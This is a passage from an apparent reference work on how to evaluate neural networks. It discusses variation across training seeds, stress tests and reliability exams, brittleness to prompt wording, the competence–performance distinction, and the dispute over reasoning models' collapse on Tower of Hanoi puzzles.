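To see whether this happens in practice, the team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also took BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images, and fine-tuned 30 copies of it on ImageNet. They tested all the copies on ordinary photographs, on several ImageNet-C corruptions at the most severe level, and on ObjectNet's newly gathered photographs. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

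| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies (%) | BiT, 30 copies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 have almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but on pixelated ones their accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. At that spread, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically be about 11 points apart, so a researcher who had trained only one copy could have reported an accuracy of 15% or 25%. The BiT results probably understate the variation, because all 30 copies share the same earlier training.

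D'Amour and colleagues use three checks to decide whether such variation is real. One compares its size with the spread expected from chance. The pixelated test has 50,000 images, so chance errors on individual images would produce a spread of less than 0.2 points, while the observed spread is 2.4.

Researchers can also check whether the copies that do best on ordinary photographs do best on the stress tests, in which case developers could choose the copy with the highest standard accuracy. For the corruptions, the correlations between the two scores were too weak to distinguish from zero. On ObjectNet, the same was true for ResNet-50, at 0.22, but the correlation for BiT was 0.47, so standard accuracy would have helped somewhat in choosing a BiT network.

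The remaining check is whether the copies differ systematically, which matters most when the spread is small. On ObjectNet, the team calculated that if errors fell randomly among the copies, a spread in accuracy as large as the one observed would have a probability of 0.002 for ResNet-50 and less than 0.001 for BiT. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the probabilities were 0.20 and 0.47, so the small differences may have been due to chance.

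*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) reached the same conclusion with many more networks. Jordan trained 60,000 copies of a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and split the test set in half. The quarter of the copies that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. A developer who trains many copies and keeps the one with the highest test score therefore gains almost nothing. Jordan also trained 1,000 copies of a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and estimated how much their true accuracy varied after removing chance errors on the test images. The standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same categories. It is not known why accuracy varies so much more between training runs under a distribution shift like this one.

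Copies with similar overall accuracy can also fail on different images. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels to 16% of ImageNet photographs on average, and to 51% of those in ObjectNet. For BiT, the figures were 6% and 25%. Some of the increase is expected, because a network that is usually wrong has hundreds of wrong labels to choose from. Still, a user who replaced one copy of ResNet-50 with another would get different labels for about half of the ObjectNet images, even though overall accuracy would hardly change.

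### An unfamiliar camera

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar problem in a network that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They repeated the last stage of its training ten times with different random starting values. The training images came from four types of camera, and the stress test used images from a fifth.

They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen diseased eye than to a randomly chosen healthy one. The ten networks varied more on the fifth camera than on the standard test. Some extra variation was bound to occur because there were only 287 images from that camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard test. But in a statistical test that allowed for the difference in size, the probability of seeing so much extra variation by chance was only 0.007.

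Two of the networks also differed in calibration, which is how well a network's predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. If a network is well calibrated, about 70% of the eyes it gives a 70% probability of disease are diseased. The two networks had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but differed clearly on the fifth. A clinic with that camera could refer different patients to a specialist depending on which network it had received, and the standard test would not have revealed the difference.

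The evidence was weaker for a network that classifies skin conditions. Ten copies varied in their accuracy on particular skin types, but chance could explain the variation for three of the four types examined. The fourth had a p-value of 0.03, which is not very persuasive when four types are tested.

### One network or a training method

As reported earlier in this reference, BERT got 0% right on the HANS sentence pairs in which the subject and object changed places. That score was correct for the one network tested, but it does not hold for BERT in general. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT for the same task 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting values of the final layer. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, but their scores on the sentences with subject and object exchanged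 ranged from 0% to 66%.

Other HANS results were more stable. The 100 copies gave reasonably consistent results on five of the test's six main categories, so retraining can support a general claim as well as undermine one.

All these copies started from the same version of BERT. D'Amour and colleagues also repeated pretraining, the first stage of BERT's training, which uses general text. They did this five times, then trained each of the five networks for the sentence task 20 times. Both stages affected the results. Accuracy on HANS had a correlation of only 0.07 with standard accuracy, and results on different stress tests were mostly weakly correlated with one another.

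A single stress-test result applies to one trained network, not to its design or the method that produced it. That is enough for a hospital deciding whether to use that network, but the hospital must test again whenever the supplier retrains it, even if the method and standard accuracy stay the same. A researcher who wants to claim that a certain design cannot learn a certain rule has to train and test several networks with that design.

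When several networks are tested, the uncertainty in the result comes from both the training runs and the test questions. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 separately pretrained copies of BERT and a method, the Multi-Bootstrap, for combining the two sources of uncertainty. A program draws 25 networks at random from the 25, allowing repeats, then draws a new set of test questions in the same way and calculates the average score. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the averages shows how uncertain the result is. Adding test questions makes each network's score more precise, but only more training runs can show how much the next network is likely to differ.

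Repeating training runs is expensive for large language models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports single runs for most of its models, the largest of which have three billion parameters. Three runs of one configuration gave average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, so the main result was stable. But the estimated benefit of the new training method on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. With only one run, the researchers could have concluded that the method either improved or worsened performance on grammar.

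The effect of the random seed on language models seems to depend on what the tester measures. Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared 50 training runs of models with up to 410 million parameters and found that training generally went the same way, with a few outliers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that predictions became more alike again across seeds late in training for larger models, but never did for smaller ones.

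But models with similar error at the end of pretraining can still differ in what they can learn next. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small language models on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two cities. The models' final pretraining errors were all within 5% of each other. The researchers then taught each model to calculate the angle between two lines connecting pairs of cities, using examples in which the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On questions that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Choosing the models with the lowest pretraining error would not have helped, since the best tenth by that measure contained only two of the 15 models that generalised well. These were small networks on an artificial task, so the result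 does not establish how much a commercial model would vary, and outside testers cannot retrain one to find out.

### An exam that requires every answer to be right

For a commercial model, then, testers can vary only the questions and the answers. *Humanity's First Exam*, the test of elementary questions, does both.

Kelly and colleagues began with 321 questions, each of which had made at least one of five models fail in four attempts. They then wrote four variants of each question, changing details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. Each variant also had to make at least one of seven models fail. For six questions the team could not find enough variants that met this requirement, which left 315 families of five questions. The team removed 64 families after testing the original questions on people, and another 115 after an audit. They then dropped one variant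 from each of the remaining 136 families, leaving 544 questions.

Each model answered every question six times. If c of n answers are correct, two formulas summarise them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. If k answers are picked at random from the n, pass@k is the probability that at least one is correct, and pass^k is the probability that all k are. Kelly and colleagues calculate a family's all-correct score by multiplying the pass^4 scores of its four questions, which gives the probability that 16 answers, four to each question, are all correct.

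Suppose a model tries each of the four questions in a family six times and gets 6, 6, 6 and 5 answers right. Its single-try accuracy is 23/24, or 95.8%. For each of the first three questions, pass^4 is 1. For the last, five of the 15 ways to pick four answers from six avoid the wrong one, so pass^4 is 5/15. The family's score is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3 = 1/3, so one wrong answer in 24 lowers it by two-thirds. With four right answers on the last question the score would be 1/15, and with three or fewer it would be zero. The score for a single family is therefore very crude, and only the average over all 136 is informative.

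The scoring is so strict that even a good model might be expected to do badly. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, the probability of 16 right answers in a row is 0.97¹⁶, or about 0.61. The table compares the actual family scores of all 18 models with two such calculations. The first treats all 16 answers as independent. The second uses the measured pass^4 for single questions and treats only the four questions in a family as independent. All figures are percentages.

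| Model | Single try | All 16 right if answers are independent | All 16 right if questions are independent | Actual family score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 70 | 90 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 65 | 84 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 59 | 84 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 59 | 81 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 49 | 77 | 80.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1 | 53 | 77 | 79.1 |
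| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.1 | 38 | 70 | 76.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 94.7 | 42 | 71 | 76.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 34 | 70 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5 | 29 | 61 | 68.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7 | 25 | 63 | 67.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 23 | 59 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1 | 11 | 45 | 56.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7 | 8 | 42 | 49.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.8 | 6 | 33 | 44.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6 | 6 | 34 | 41.6 |
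| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 1 | 14 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 0 | 8 | 18.6 |

Every model did much better than it would have if its errors were independent, because a model tends to get the same questions wrong repeatedly and answers most of the others correctly every time. Asking a strong model again therefore helps little. Allowing GPT-6.2 Astra four tries at each question instead of one raised its score by only 0.1 points. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in the family scores came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right.

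For the leading models, the actual score is only slightly higher than it would be if mistakes on different questions were independent, so a model that fails one question is only a little more likely than usual to fail its close variants. In most families where a leading model made any mistake, it missed only one of the four questions. This is hard to explain if the model lacks a skill that all four require.

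But different models often fail the same variant, so the failures are not random slips either. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. Of the 108 answers to that question, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 of the 324 answers to the other three questions combined. The audit had found nothing ambiguous in it. Something in that version makes it hard for models, although the change was supposed to be superficial.

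Kelly and colleagues also report how often at least one of a model's 16 answers to a question was right, which was between 98.5% and 100% for every model. They take this as evidence that models rarely lack the ability to solve these problems. But this is a very low standard, since random guessing would meet it 99% of the time if the questions had four options each.

The scores also depend on how much reasoning the model does before it answers. With its reasoning effort set to low, Gemini 4 Carbon's family score fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. Nearly all of the loss was on mathematical and rule-following tasks, where its score fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while on visual tasks it fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. A claim about a model's reliability therefore has to specify the reasoning setting. Refusals also count as failures. If they and a few technical failures were excluded, Claude Opus 5.5 would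 have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0%.

### Choosing questions because a model failed them

The exam contains only questions that some model had already answered incorrectly, and selecting questions this way can exaggerate a model's error rate. As an extreme example, suppose a model gives a wrong answer 1% of the time, at random, whatever the question. If testers ask it each question four times, it will fail at least once on about 4% of them. If they keep only those questions, at least a quarter of the model's answers to them will have been wrong, even though they are no harder for it than the rest. When the testers ask those questions again, the error rate will return to about 1%.

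The exam avoids this mistake because its scores come from new answers. Also, 16 of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting questions, so their failures played no part in the selection. But models may share weaknesses with their predecessors, so the questions are probably still harder for them than ordinary easy questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's error rate of 2.2% is therefore not an estimate of its error rate on simple everyday requests, which could be much lower.

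Selection may also affect comparisons between companies. Of the seven models used to choose variants, three were from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models inherit weaknesses from older models made by the same company, the exam tests the weaknesses of Google's and Anthropic's models more than those of OpenAI's. This could explain part of OpenAI's lead, though the size of the effect can't be determined from the published scores.

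### How much depends on wording

Kelly and colleagues changed the content of each question slightly, whereas Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, changed only the form. They took eight existing tests and added typing errors, extra spaces, quotation marks, emotional phrases and other irrelevant material, or had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six models with public parameters from the Llama and Qwen families.

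They divide the variance in whether answers are right or wrong into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance between wordings of the same question

The brittleness score is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between wordings of the same question. Suppose a test has four questions. A model gets one right in every wording, one wrong in every wording, and the other two right in half of the wordings. The total variance is 0.25. The average variance between wordings is (0 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.25)/4, or 0.125, so the brittleness score is 50%.

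Most of the Llama and Qwen models had scores around 50%. The two commercial models varied less overall, but wording still accounted for more than a quarter of their variance. These figures are upper limits, because each model answered each version only once. If an answer changed from right to wrong, the new wording might have caused it, or the model might have changed its answer even if asked the original version again. This problem should be smaller for Claude Opus 4.5, which the team ran at zero temperature. Collecting several answers to each version, as *Humanity's First Exam* did, would have separated the two causes.

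A model can have a high brittleness score even if wording causes few errors. For example, a model that answers 100 questions in ten wordings each, and gets one wording wrong on ten of the questions, is right 99% of the time. Its brittleness score is still 91%, because almost all of its very small variance comes from wording. Romanou and colleagues found that wording accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU, a well-known set of multiple-choice questions, perhaps because current models can already answer most of them.

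On the six multiple-choice tests, the most harmful change to individual words, such as typing errors or extra spaces, lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. Adding characters such as quotation marks around the question lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by up to 21.6 points but GPT-5's by only 0.8. Paraphrasing had little effect on the accuracy of any model except GPT-5, which lost 5.7 points. Each figure is for the most harmful change of its kind, so a typical change would lower accuracy less.

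A single change of form altered the ranking of the six Llama and Qwen models in 63% of cases. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since models with nearly equal scores can swap places, and the team did not report how often repeating the original test would have changed the order. But the type of change mattered. Rankings before and after had a correlation of about 0.65 when the team added quotation marks or line breaks, and about 0.9 when they split words or put spaces around punctuation.

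When another language model grades the answers, the wording of its instructions can also affect the grades. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, calculated the uncertainty in such results, including the part due to the choice of grading model and the phrasing of its instructions. In tests of safety and political ideology, standard errors that ignored these choices were 53% to 70% too small. Grading more answers with the same model and instructions would make the underestimate worse, because the calculated error would keep shrinking while the effect of those choices stayed the same.

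## Deciding whether a failure shows an inability

A network may fail a sound question every time and still have the ability that the tester wanted to measure. The inference from "it failed" to "it cannot" has two premises:

1. If the network had the ability, it would succeed at this task.
2. The network fails at this task.

If a network fails a task, and having a certain ability would have been enough to succeed, then the network lacks that ability. A stress test can show that the network fails, but not that the ability would have been enough. Often it wouldn't have been, because nearly every task requires other things as well.

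Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues argue in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) that a failure should lower our confidence that a model has an ability, but justifies denying the ability only if no other explanation of the failure is equally good. Their example is the trouble language models had counting the r's in "strawberry". Software splits text into chunks called tokens before a model receives it, and may split this word into "str", "aw" and "berry". A model that receives these chunks instead of individual letters may miscount the letters even if it can count. A tester could check this by putting spaces between the letters.

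People also fail in ways that reveal little about what they know. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. They may know the story well but not have checked the name.

### Competence and performance

The distinction between competence and performance, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in the 1960s, helps here. Competence is an underlying ability, and performance is its expression on a given occasion under given constraints. An English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" has made a performance error, while one who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin lacks competence in Mandarin.

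Firestone argues that researchers should apply this distinction to machines, as psychologists do to infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. Psychologists removed that constraint by using puppet shows, and babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, which showed that they expected objects to fall. Removing a constraint can also provide evidence of an inability. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to speak, perhaps only because of the shape of their vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

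Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, without mentioning knowledge. They complain that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance unevenly, asking whether a language model succeeded by using a trick but seldom whether it failed for some reason other than a lack of competence.

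Millière and Rathkopf describe three things that can make a network fail a test of an ability it has. The first is an auxiliary demand, something the test requires besides the ability it is supposed to measure. Such a demand must lower performance and be conceptually separate from the ability. The second is a limit on computation. They cite an experimental model that can repeat an internal calculation as often as the tester chooses. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars "but had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks", although its parameters and the question were the same. The third is interference between processes inside the network. Small networks trained on a type of arithmetic had learned a general method, but answers memorised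 earlier in training still spoiled their results on new problems. Researchers discovered this by examining the networks' internal workings, so a purely behavioural test could have missed it.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, measured the effect of one common auxiliary demand. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. To test whether it has learned that verbs agree with their subjects, a tester can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". The tester can instead quote the same words, ask which word is most likely to come next, and compare the probabilities of the two answers. The auxiliary demand in this second method is that the model must report a judgement about language as well as make one.

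Hu and Levy compared models' answers to prompted questions with the probabilities the models assigned to text. They tested three models from the Flan-T5 family and three from the GPT-3 family on predicting a sentence's last word, choosing the more plausible of two words and judging grammar. The answers did not match the probabilities, and the two generally diverged more as the task became less like plain word prediction. The probabilities were usually at least as accurate as the answers. Hu and Levy conclude that failing a prompted test isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks a piece of grammatical knowledge. The models were small or early, so the size of the effect may be different today. This is hard to check because companies often hide these probabilities. OpenAI restricted access to them for one of its models two days before the paper was accepted.

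Katzir (2023), in *Why large language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition*, argues instead that a language model's failures are failures of competence. There is a good case for this. People struggle with sentences such as "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased caught escaped", but with time and a pencil they can work out who did what. This improvement is evidence that they know a rule that limited memory had kept them from applying. Anyone who explains a network's failure the same way should be able to identify both the rule and the obstacle. A model that performs a fixed calculation for each word has no extra time to use. And if the model assigns a higher probability to an ungrammatical sentence than to a grammatical one, it is unclear where its knowledge of grammar could be.

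This argument works best against excuses for failures in the probabilities themselves. It is weaker against excuses for failures on prompted questions, because Hu and Levy found that the probabilities often contained information missing from the answers. It is weaker still for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, because they often do improve with more time. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, also considers it premature to use the distinction between competence and performance to dismiss language models' relevance to linguistics.

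Firestone wants fair comparisons between species to give both sides equivalent constraints, but a network tested on its own has no second side. The tester can still remove one constraint at a time, using the network's own earlier score as the baseline. The tester should not rely on human intuitions about which constraints matter, because networks don't get nervous or bored but may be seriously hindered by a demand that people barely notice, such as keeping count of letters.

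### Four puzzles of increasing size

The best-known recent dispute over whether a failure shows an inability began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. The researchers gave reasoning models four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n discs from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
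| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space, without moving backwards | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs, with a boat for two |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into a given stack, moving only the top block of any pile | Roughly proportional to n |

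The main models were Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, each compared with a version that did not write out its reasoning. Each model made 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move made the whole attempt a failure. Solutions could be longer than necessary.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as or better than the reasoning models. On medium-sized ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which depended on the model and the puzzle, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less, though most were far from the token limit.

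Two other findings seemed to show that the models could not follow a procedure reliably. When Shojaee and colleagues included an algorithm for solving the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The length of a solution also did not predict success across puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always completed the 31 moves of the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, but it failed the 11-move River Crossing puzzle, typically going wrong at about the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that large River Crossing puzzles might be rare in the training data. They concluded that current methods "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

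### How a small error rate becomes a collapse

Ten discs need 1,023 moves. If a model gets each move right with a probability of 99.9%, and its errors are independent, the chance of a perfect solution is

0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36

The same calculation gives 77% for eight discs and less than 2% for twelve. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. A graph of success against the number of discs therefore appears to show a sudden collapse, even though the accuracy of each move stays the same.

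A steep fall is therefore poor evidence that a model has stopped reasoning. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) reran this kind of test with nine puzzles and six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and again found sharp drops in accuracy. They expected genuine reasoning to degrade gradually and pattern matching to fail abruptly, but the formula for compounding errors, which their paper includes, predicts an abrupt fall in both cases. They also define the point of collapse as the steepest part of the curve, so any falling curve has a point of collapse, even if it falls gradually.

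Still, a constant error rate does not fit the 2025 results. With ten discs, the first illegal move typically came after about 100 moves. At 99.9% accuracy per move, failed attempts would have lasted about 430 moves on average. An accuracy of 99% would explain earlier errors better, but a model would then solve the five-disc puzzle only 73% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it nearly every time. Claude also sometimes failed within 50 moves on twelve discs, though it got through more than 100 on ten. Its moves must have become less reliable as the puzzle grew.

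Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation that doesn't require a failure of reasoning. At each step, a model has to pick out a few relevant tokens from everything written so far. They propose that it does this slightly inaccurately, that the inaccuracies add up as the text gets longer, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: r, a rate of noise, and q, the number of ways in which the output can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

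accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task. Suppose r is 0.000025. Accuracy is then 98% for 100 moves, 63% for 200 and 22% for 400. With independent errors, a model that completed 100 moves 98% of the time would still complete 400 about 93% of the time.

To test the formula, Raju and Netrapalli asked models for only the first c moves of a ten-disc puzzle. They labelled the discs in random order so that a memorised solution would not work, and gave the models a rule that determines which disc to move using only the move number. Accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed as c grew, closely following the predicted curve. The formula also fitted most of the other tasks they tried. It did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ordinary addition at all until the prompt made the model use a particular method. These results show that gradual accumulation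 of error can account for a collapse when the model does not have to discover a strategy, although other mechanisms could produce a similar curve.

Shojaee and colleagues tested another explanation, that models fail because they choose their words partly at random. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which removes that randomness, and it collapsed at eight discs. With randomness, it had solved 18.2% of eight-disc puzzles and collapsed at nine. Random word choice was therefore not the main cause. But a model at temperature zero still makes mistakes, so this experiment does not rule out accumulating error.

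### Answer limits, impossible puzzles and programs

The first widely discussed reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus. Lawsen argued that long solutions could exceed the limit on a model's output. At about ten tokens per move, twelve discs take about 41,000 tokens and thirteen take 82,000, so a limit of 64,000 rules out thirteen or more. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those sizes. But the collapse came at about eight discs, which need only 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models choose to stop early, quoting one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain an unfinished list of moves, but not an illegal move about 40 moves into a 255-move solution.

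Later experiments also count against the length explanation. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reran the Tower of Hanoi with a 30,000-token limit, and no answer was cut short. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had just reached. The model still failed at around eight discs, and they infer that the structure of the puzzle was too complex for it. That inference goes too far, because asking in stages shortens each answer, but the model must still make just as many moves without an error.

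Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was much stronger. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the original study marked models wrong for not solving it. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases too. They argue that their conclusion still holds because most models already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable river-crossing puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. Gemini also had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two, the cases that now support Shojaee and colleagues' argument. The models Shojaee and colleagues tested did fail on those small puzzles, and neither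 length nor impossibility explains why, but the failure is specific to those models.

Lawsen also asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, which has 32,767 moves. Lawsen reports very high accuracy, though from too few attempts for a reliable estimate. Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model can reproduce one without understanding it. They compare this to a calculus exam, where a student who uses software to integrate has not shown the skill the exam is meant to test.

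The two sides are testing different required behaviours. One is producing a correct procedure for any number of discs, and the other is carrying out 1,000 steps by itself without a mistake. Writing out every move is an auxiliary demand when testing the first, and asking for a program removes it, but it is the very ability being tested in the second. Shojaee and colleagues' results support a claim about carrying out steps, but their conclusion is about reasoning in general.

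Their experiment with supplied algorithms was meant to separate finding a method from following it, and it does so reasonably well for the Tower of Hanoi. For Checker Jumping, however, the supplied algorithm was a search that tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends, so a model that followed it would still have had to find the solution. *LEAD* (2026) uses a better design, in which the prompt gives an optimal strategy for each puzzle. The model must write down each move and the resulting position, so the tester can tell a badly chosen move from a mistake in updating the board. The experiment also compares solving the puzzle in one long text with solving each step in isolation.

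In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) generate their puzzles at random to address the worry about memorised programs. Each puzzle has a hidden rule made of many small conditions on a string of ones and zeros. The model receives the first g conditions and 32 labelled examples, and must identify the next condition from 220 possibilities. It has to work out how the known conditions affected the labels and cancel their effect. As g increases, the model has to do more calculation but does not need more examples.

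They tested two commercial models, Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8, with and without the ability to run code.

| Known conditions | Sol 5.6 without code | Opus 4.8 without code | Sol 5.6 with code | Opus 4.8 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

The models could write programs that solved these unfamiliar puzzles, so their failures without code did not come from lacking a method. An experiment supports this reading by showing that two smaller models could not carry out the right procedure even with it in front of them. After each model had solved one step by running a program, Koplow and colleagues left the program in view but stopped the model from running it. Accuracy on the next step fell to 0.4% or less, about the level of guessing, and three chances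 to revise the answer did not help.

The collapse is real, and it still occurs in models newer than those of 2025. The best-supported explanation is that models become unreliable when they carry out long calculations unaided. The collapse does not establish the broader claim about barriers to reasoning. Koplow and colleagues themselves see signs that reasoning models can solve some problems unlike those in their training. One of their examples is the solution OpenAI reported in September 2026 to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

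### Five controls after a failure

Before looking for a deeper cause, the tester should confirm that the network passes very easy cases in the same format. The controls that follow change first the task and then the network itself.

| Control | If performance recovers | If performance stays low |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the auxiliary demand | The demand was hiding the ability | The cause is a different demand or a missing ability |
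| Read the answer another way | The network had the information but did not express it in its reply | The information is missing from both outputs |
| Reset the decision threshold | The network's scores still separate the categories, but the cut-off was in the wrong place | The scores no longer separate the categories |
| Add examples to the prompt | The network had not identified the task, or it learned something from the examples | Unclear instructions are an unlikely cause |
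| Train briefly on the altered condition | The network can learn the behaviour, but its earlier training had not taught it | The network may be unable to learn the behaviour from that much data |

Removing a demand from a task works best when the rest of the task stays the same. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that models got long multiplications wrong because they lost track of each digit's place. They told Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite each number as a polynomial, so that 7,869 became 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9, which labels every digit with its place. Flash then outperformed the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro given an ordinary prompt, so its earlier errors had not shown that it couldn't multiply.

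Changing a test's format can also make the task harder. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro take turns at the Tower of Hanoi, expecting cooperation to help. The pair began to struggle with only four discs, making mostly legal moves but going back and forth without finishing. A tester who used only this version would have greatly underestimated the model.

When a network's written reply is wrong, testers can check for the right answer another way, usually by comparing probabilities, as Hu and Levy did. If a company hides the probabilities, the tester can ask the network to choose between two options or to write a program. Finding the right answer this way shows that the information was present somewhere in the network, but it doesn't help a customer who sees only the written reply.

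When a network turns a score into a category, it may fail only because the threshold is badly placed. Suppose a network labels a photograph "cow" if its score is above 0.5. By day, cows score between 0.7 and 0.9 and other animals between 0.1 and 0.3. At dusk the scores fall to between 0.35 and 0.45 for cows and below 0.15 for other animals. The network now misses every cow, but a threshold of 0.25 would find them all. The tester should choose the new threshold on one set of photographs and measure accuracy on another, because the best threshold for a small set will look good partly by luck. In the study of closed and open outlines, resetting the threshold did not remove the drop in accuracy. Yes-or-no questions to a language model involve a similar threshold, since a model may tend to answer "yes" whatever the sentence. This may be one reason why Hu and Levy got better results from comparing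 two sentences than from judging each alone.

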